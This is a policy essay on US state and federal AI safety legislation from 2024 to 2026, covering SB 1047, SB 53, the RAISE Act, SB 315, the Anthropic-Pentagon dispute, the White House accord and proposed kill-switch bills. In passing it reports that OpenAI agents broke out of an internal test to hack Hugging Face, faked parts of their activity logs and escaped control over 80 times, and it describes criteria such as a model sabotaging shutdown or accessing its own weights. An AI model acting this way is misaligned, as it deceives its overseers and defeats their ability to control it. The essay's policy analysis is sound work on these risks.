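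On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel order under a different law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law behind the California case requires a bad motive, while the majority held that the second law does not. The Pentagon had shown that Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break the company's terms. The judges accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions, but the decision depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

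Anthropic's dispute with the government over Claude fits the pattern of a cautious company and an impatient government, but Anthropic was setting conditions on how a customer could use its product, not asking for a law or a limit on how fast anyone develops AI. That makes the dispute more like the encryption fight of the 1990s, when the government wanted a product to work in a way that served its security agencies, and companies refused. But the technology industry was not as united over Claude as it mostly was against key escrow.

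Anthropic kept its terms when doing so was expensive, which is good evidence that it was sincere about those two uses. It is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would accept a binding limit on development. OpenAI's deal also shows that one company can achieve little by refusing, because the customer can go to another supplier the same day. A law against the two uses would have covered every supplier, so Anthropic would have had no reason to fight alone.

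Lin's ruling protects a developer that publicly criticises official AI policy, but the appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon exclude a developer because of restrictions built into its models, whatever the reason for them. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the court declines, a developer that builds safety limits into a model may have to choose between those limits and military contracts.

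## State laws in the United States and the developers' part in them

State legislatures sent governors four bills on frontier AI between 2024 and 2026. These bills are a more direct test of the value of a developer's support than the cigarette and CFC cases, because the same few companies responded to several versions of one idea. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the first. He and the governors of New York and Illinois signed the other three, none of which lets the state stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

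### SB 1047 and the veto

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), before training such a model a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, a way to shut the whole system down, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have updated which models the law covered.

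For a first offence, a developer could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train its model, and for later offences up to 30%. The attorney general could also have held a developer liable for harm or for an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

OpenAI was among the bill's Silicon Valley opponents (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*), arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes in July 2024, objecting mainly to a proposed new agency and to the state enforcing safety standards before any harm had occurred. It wanted developers to write their own safety plans and be held responsible if a poor plan led to a catastrophe. In August legislators dropped the agency but kept the board,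 and they limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he wasn't certain.

Other insiders were less hesitant, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill, as did Hinton and Bengio. Musk also supported it, while the California congresswoman Nancy Pelosi warned that it would harm innovation, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the dangers were "hypothetical", Mission Local reports. The State Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15.

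Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by cost and computing power. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security, and that a large model would face strict standards even when it did basic tasks. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems were developing. But he agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

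Newsom's main objection can't fully explain the veto. A year later he signed a law with the same computing threshold and an added revenue threshold, so its main duties fell on even fewer companies. The two bills differed more in what they required those companies to do.

### SB 53: disclosure instead of safety standards

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to lead a working group on frontier AI. Their June 2025 report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and government checks what they disclose. Wiener based SB 53 on the report.

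Under SB 53, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. But the law doesn't set a level of safety that models must meet. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it as simply requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with the risks.

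A stronger earlier version had passed that committee by 10 votes to 0. On September 5, 2025, legislators cut it back to address opponents' objections. The California Legislature's analysis for the final Assembly debate lists 13 changes. Legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers and the whistleblower protections for contractors.

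*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the tech industry. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that Encode, an AI policy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments. The two accounts are compatible, since the industry had clear reason to lobby a governor who had already vetoed one bill.

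Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the cuts. In its letter to legislators, it contrasted the bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and said the new duties would formalise what it and many of its competitors already did. It said it still wanted a law because competition might otherwise tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes.

OpenAI and several trade groups still opposed the bill and asked for a national policy instead. The trade groups complained that a $1 million fine was excessive for a paperwork error and wanted 60 days to correct violations. They also objected that the bill would exempt small firms able to build dangerous models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. Newsom had made much the same objection to SB 1047, but he signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025.

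### New York's governor rewrites the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Alex Bores, in June 2025. That version required developers to have safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Anthropic took no formal position, though its co-founder Jack Clark worried that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies.

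Governor Kathy Hochul did not act on the bill until December. She reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its entire text with California's law, then negotiated a compromise with Bores, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support after she settled the terms.

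According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments Hochul signed on March 27, 2026 cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million, and adopted California's revenue threshold. They also removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. Accounts of the audit requirement differ. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that negotiators removed it after months of heavy industry influence, while WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) describes a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to cover it.

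New York kept the 72-hour deadline. It also gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). This power may matter more than the size of the fines, because the office could tighten requirements without a new vote in the legislature. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### Illinois puts the audits back

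Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law on the same template. The law requires developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also requires an independent audit every year, which no other state does.

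TechNet, a trade group that had fought SB 53, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments. This time OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. It passed the Illinois House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it, according to the Daily Herald. Legislators made concessions. The law gives injured people no right to sue under it, and an amendment delayed much of it, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes SB315 Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits for Frontier AI*. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that the audits and most other duties start in January 2028, a year after a ban on false statements about catastrophic risk.

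In the annual audit, the auditor checks only whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

| Bill | Main duties | Maximum fine | Developers' positions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Safeguards before training, ability to shut down, no release at unreasonable risk, audits | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | OpenAI opposed; Anthropic cautiously favourable after changes; Musk in favour | Vetoed |
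| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Published framework, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI opposed | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act as first passed (New York, 2025) | Safety plan, reports within 72 hours, no release at unreasonable risk | $10 million, then $30 million | Anthropic undecided and critical of its breadth | Governor demanded changes |
| RAISE Act, final form (New York, 2026) | Published framework, reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour | Starts January 2027 |
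| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Published framework, reports within 72 hours, annual audits | $1 million, then $3 million | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour | Most duties start January 2028 |

### Did support carry the bills?

SB 1047 failed despite support from insiders, and SB 53 became law despite OpenAI's opposition, so the companies' positions predict the results poorly. The content of the bills predicts them better. Governors approved all three disclosure laws but neither of the two bill versions that would have barred the release of a dangerous model.

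The order of events also suggests that weakening a bill won it support. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 just after the cuts, and went from criticizing the RAISE Act to supporting it as the bill was weakened. It had moved the same way on SB 1047. This doesn't make its support insincere, since it had said from the start that it preferred plans written by developers. But a company that supports a bill once the bill requires little more than the company already does has done little to push legislators toward stricter rules.

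Illinois is the exception, because OpenAI supported a law there, SB 315, that was stricter than the one it had fought in California nine months earlier. One likely reason is cost, since a company that has written a framework for California can file nearly the same document in Illinois. Another is that a common standard across states suits a national company. Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the US market for AI, so matching laws there come close to a national rule. The Hugging Face break-in can't explain the change, because the legislature passed SB 315 before the break-in became public.

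The companies' support may have made a difference to SB 315. TechNet's claim that the audits were unworkable was harder to believe when two of the firms that would have to undergo them disagreed. It's hard to say how much this mattered, since the vote wasn't close. Still, SB 315 kept its audits when the trade groups opposed it without OpenAI, whereas SB 53 lost its audits when they opposed it together.

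In California and New York, legislators were willing to pass stronger bills than the governors would sign. Newsom had economic reasons for caution, apart from any particular lobbyist's influence. In his veto message, he noted that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The industry has since become even more important to the state. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), AI companies there attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Political ambition probably mattered too. Newsom and Pritzker are both often mentioned as presidential candidates, and a record on AI could attract voters or drive away donors. But ambition alone is a weak explanation, because it could lead a governor either to sign a bill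 or to veto it.

The expert working group gave Newsom a respectable way to sign a bill after vetoing one, and SB 53 takes its main idea from the group's report. But legislators didn't follow the report's advice when it was inconvenient. They removed the audits even though the group had stressed independent evaluation, and raised the revenue threshold despite its warning against thresholds based on company size. The group's advice seems to have helped most where it matched what the governor already wanted.

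Public concern grew sharply after the incidents of summer 2026. The four decisions had already been made by then, so this growth can't explain them, but it helps explain what state officials have done since.

### What SB 53 missed

California's law is the only one of the three whose main duties are in force, and the Hugging Face break-in was its first serious test. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report to the state. OpenAI therefore had no duty under the law to report it.

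The gap comes from the amendments. An earlier draft covered major cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, according to a press release from Wiener's office. In the final law, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a cyberattack counts only if it does catastrophic harm. METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The emergency office defends the narrow scope, saying the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

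Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, thinks its mandatory audits could have led to better precautions. This is plausible but hard to prove, because an annual audit might easily have missed agents that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. An audit required by law would at least have had a firmer legal basis than the investigation that followed. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret opposing it. Khanna still thinks regulation belongs at the federal level.

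There is little public evidence that companies obey the law in other respects. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Compliance is hard to check partly because the summaries of internal risks are confidential. Employees could provide some of the missing information, but the law protects only those in critical safety roles, and only when they report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law itself. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* argues that companies could legally have fired many of the insiders who have spoken out.

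SB 53 mainly adds to existing practice by requiring a company to keep the promises in its own framework or risk a fine. The company may still change those promises if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So OpenAI's policy of loosening its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system looks compatible with the law. The maximum fine for one violation is only 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. A fine that small would hardly deter a company that expected a real advantage from racing ahead.

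In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes the request as a reversal of the company's earlier opposition. OpenAI may have learned from the hack. It may also have come to expect stricter rules and wanted to help write them.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53 and similar laws, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. It accepts that California will need to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, and to respond to recursive self-improvement. The argument depends on the evidence reaching the state, which didn't happen through the reporting system in July. The state's first annual summary of incident reports is due by January 1, 2027, and should show whether companies have reported anything.

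### Orders, a lawsuit and a city hearing

On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The order revives parts of the bill he vetoed, according to LAist's article of the same title (2026). CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the order calls for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents and that Newsom also signed two bills to strengthen safeguards. The order instructs agencies, not companies, and any duty on developers would need a basis in a statute. Research into a kill switch is also a much weaker measure than requiring developers to have one, as SB 1047 would have done.

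California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has used older laws to go further. He announced an investigation in September, then served a subpoena on OpenAI and said his office was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued the company, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight and misled the public about its precautions.

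The suit makes one claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and another under public nuisance law. Neither is brought under SB 53. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 episodes counted as one violation, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe $400,000 between them, a trivial sum for either. The court order Bonta also wants could matter much more, because a judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests models, which no state AI law does.

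OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major lab has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The objection is fair about the remedy, since a court order would not bind OpenAI's competitors, but not about OpenAI's own responsibility. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

In October, former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture to the New York City Council, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSAT. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic the month before, said it was more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI on its current path. Current staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta testified that their companies took safety seriously. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked each of them to give a figure for the worst-case risk. Morgan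 Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know and that the figure didn't matter, because even a 1% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

Dwyer also said that developers should not train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. No state has enacted a standard that strict. Under current laws, a state could hold OpenAI to this standard only if the company wrote it into its own framework.

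The council is considering rules that would require disclosure about AI tools and third-party approval of AI systems in the city, and would give whistleblowers a share of the fines. Company representatives were open to some of these ideas. Anthropic's Logan Graham welcomed "smart regulation" and said that state and local governments have a role to play. Cities in California and Illinois have less freedom to pass similar rules, because California's SB 53 restricts local rules on frontier models and Illinois's SB 315 reserves AI regulation for the state.

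More states may soon act. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November and gained attorney general's offices in five states, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. But Congress could undo much of what the states have done. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bring the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

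## The US federal government since September 2026

The FRONTIER Act is the latest of several federal attempts to override state AI laws, and none of the earlier ones became a statute. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

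Federal pressure affected some states even without a statute. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that a Republican legislator's AI safety bill was "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's safety plans and incident reports resembled those in California's SB 53. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed to treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as already overridden wherever they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

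In September 2026, the heads of the leading AI developers asked for limits from an administration that had spent much of the past year trying to remove existing limits.

### Seventeen days in September

Amodei's essay appeared on Saturday, September 12. On Monday Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Philip Morris, DuPont and Facebook all asked for rules, but none expected those rules to bankrupt it. Trump seems to have distrusted the request because it was odd, though a voter might conclude for the same reason that the danger must be real.

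Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. The second claim has some basis. In June his administration used export controls against an Anthropic model. That month he also ordered a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). But a developer can decline a voluntary examination, and export controls do little to restrict how a company trains or tests a model in the United States.

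Republican leaders in Congress mostly deferred to the president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies could regulate themselves and slow down if they wanted to, but that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. His position does not address the problem the companies had described, which is that none of them can slow down alone without falling behind. Senator John Barrasso, the majority whip, saw no solution likely to get a vote. Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write its own rules first. Senator Rick Scott doubted that Congress could manage anything so large and asked, "did we pass a budget?", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

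Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating the most promising bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill was in trouble before Amodei published anything. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported on September 11 that the negotiators disagreed about how far to go. On September 29 Cruz said they still had no agreement and that his committee would not act before the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

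Seventeen days is a short time to judge by, since the House had only one working week left before its election break and Congress rarely passes anything important that fast. It is more telling that support from four of the best-known people in the industry didn't settle the senators' disagreement or win over any Republican leader who had been opposed.

### The accord

Trump's main response was a meeting on September 29, where he and six company representatives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic and Brockman for OpenAI. The other four were Elon Musk (xAI), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia), according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*.

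The accord has four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models, during and after training, for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and to make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

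Companies face no penalty for breaking these promises. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Infosecurity Magazine notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it establishes no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Each company can therefore choose who audits it and how, and the auditor reports to that company's board. None of the accord's four layers limits the speed of AI development, which was the subject of Amodei's essay.

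The signatories of the accord write that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and then commit to the steps whether or not a law requires them. People who were present interpreted this differently. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) takes this praise to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

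The accord was arguably a step towards law. By signing it, the president and companies as reluctant as Meta and Nvidia endorsed the principle that outsiders should audit frontier developers. Only months earlier, a trade group had argued against Illinois's audits. A senator who wants to make audits compulsory can now cite Trump's endorsement of outside audits.

However, President Biden obtained similar voluntary commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023, and three years later Congress had not turned them into law. The accord also closely resembles the kind of industry-wide programme that most reduced demand for regulation in experiments by Malhotra and colleagues.

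The accord didn't stall the Senate talks, because Everett and Gold reported the stalemate on the morning of the signing. It also didn't stop House members from publishing stricter plans in November. But within the executive branch, it has served as a substitute for law. If a bill reaches Trump's desk, he can point to the accord and say that the companies have already dealt with the problem.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the law firm Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. Users had already sued four developers, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI development, and a voluntary accord does not exempt companies from antitrust law.

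A White House order signed the same day directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and to propose a legal definition within 60 days. If Congress adopted such a definition, a bill to ban superintelligence would need a different term for what it bans. On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by four officials including the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It will coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

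### What the bills would compel

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on July 23. The bill would require developers to keep the technical means to slow, restrict or shut down their systems. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and earned their operator at least $500 million in a year. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order the company to act.

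Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the events that could trigger an order under the Act. They include unintended behaviour by an AI system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage. Certain signs of lost control could also trigger an order, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). SB 53, by comparison, counts loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. Orders would have to be proportionate, so officials might begin by telling a company to disable one ability or cut off some users.

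A company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day. If Anthropic's revenue for 2026 is around $60 billion, the maximum fine would be about 12% of its daily revenue of roughly $164 million. A fine that large could change a company's behavior, but California's maximum of $1 million per violation probably can't.

But the act might not have applied to the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the act covers only systems a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's internal tests and involved an unreleased model.

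Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports other objections from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He thinks it very unlikely that the government could use the power fast enough to stop an intrusion, and he expects companies to aim for the legal minimum when they might otherwise compete on safety. His first objection is a good one against government orders, but it is weaker against the duty to have a working switch, since a company could use the switch without waiting for an order. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a version that leaves companies in control of the switch, according to Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026).

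The FRONTIER Act would regulate more of the development process. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Larger developers would have additional duties, including risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A new under secretary of commerce could license the outside assessors.

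The commerce secretary could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power could apply to a model before its release. But the secretary would first have to know about the danger, and in July even OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing.

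In return, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Roll Call reports that the restriction would last three years. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose own bill the White House opposed, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

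The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar bill has no public text. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that in September the three were discussing letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block an unsafe model. The same part of the bill would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks. How much this would require of developers depends mainly on the meaning of "reasonable", for which Reuters couldn't find a definition.

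Two House plans appeared on November 19. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties for violations, and create emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, according to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Trahan summarized a rewritten FRONTIER Act that would leave stricter state laws in force. Lau and colleagues write that her new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

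The Sanders and Casar bill goes furthest. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until its new federal agency exists. Crowell & Moring report that the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to break into secured systems and to keep running when someone tries to shut it down. Some existing models can already do the first two, so the ban's scope depends heavily on how many criteria a system would have to meet. Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the ban, plans a separate bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until other safeguards are in place.

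### What Anthropic drafted for itself

Company support is easier to find for principles than for any of these bills. Safety groups such as ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation back the Kill Switch Act, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, was not one of the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act. Amodei opposes a pause, which puts him at odds with the Sanders and Casar bill.

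A draft bill that Anthropic gave to members of Congress in the autumn is the best evidence of what a developer would accept. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. Registered outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and tell the Department of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent danger.

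The department could seek to block a model only if the danger were foreseeable, near-term and on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it. Anthropic's June framework had listed court action as one of several options, and the company chose it here. Anthropic has an obvious interest in keeping other agencies out, given its fight with the Pentagon.

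The draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act on this point, since that bill would let the commerce secretary issue the emergency order. It would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In an essay published on November 30, a few weeks after the draft became known, Amodei asked for a broader blocking power and a federal floor.

Anthropic may have changed its mind after writing the draft, or it may have written the draft to suit a Republican Congress and a hostile president. The draft was an early, private version, so one shouldn't read too much into each clause. A new draft that matched the November essay would suggest that the essay was sincere.

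The proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | Main duties | Who could stop a model | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to shut systems down; report incidents within 15 days | Homeland Security secretary | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Risk frameworks, audits, incident reports | Commerce secretary | Introduced; Trahan is rewriting it |
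| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Show reasonable precautions; admit government auditors | Government, perhaps through the courts | No public text |
| SAFE AI Act (House) | Safety frameworks, incident reports | Federal government, in an emergency | Outline only |
| Anthropic's draft | Testing, safety plans, outside evaluators | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Private draft |
| Sanders and Casar bill | No superintelligence; a pause on advanced AI | New federal agency | No realistic path to a vote so far |

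### A shutdown power without a slowdown

Many legislators who want a power to stop dangerous models do not want to slow AI development. On October 8, Lieu and the Kentucky Republican Brett Guthrie both backed a kill switch but said that slowing development was not a viable option, according to MeriTalk. Guthrie argued that China would carry on. Lieu recommended his bill partly because it would not dictate how companies build models.

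Their position is coherent. A kill switch limits a particular system after something has gone wrong, while a waiting period limits every frontier developer all the time. A kill switch also costs the industry much less and gives China no obvious advantage. But it does little about recursive self-improvement, the danger that prompted Amodei's essays and *Pacing the Frontier*.

None of the main bills, as their sponsors describe them, contains anything like Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait. Trahan's new clauses on recursive self-improvement come closest. They would not slow developers down, but audits could give the government the information it would need to limit the pace of development later.

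### Counting votes

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On December 1, Lau and colleagues put the new House at at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans, with three of the 435 seats unaccounted for. Democrats will have a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate, which must include independents who side with them, such as Sanders. The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill.

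| Step | Votes needed | Democrats have | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 (9%) |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 (25%) |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 of 173 (18%) |

If Democrats won all three remaining House seats, they would still be 28 votes short of an override there.

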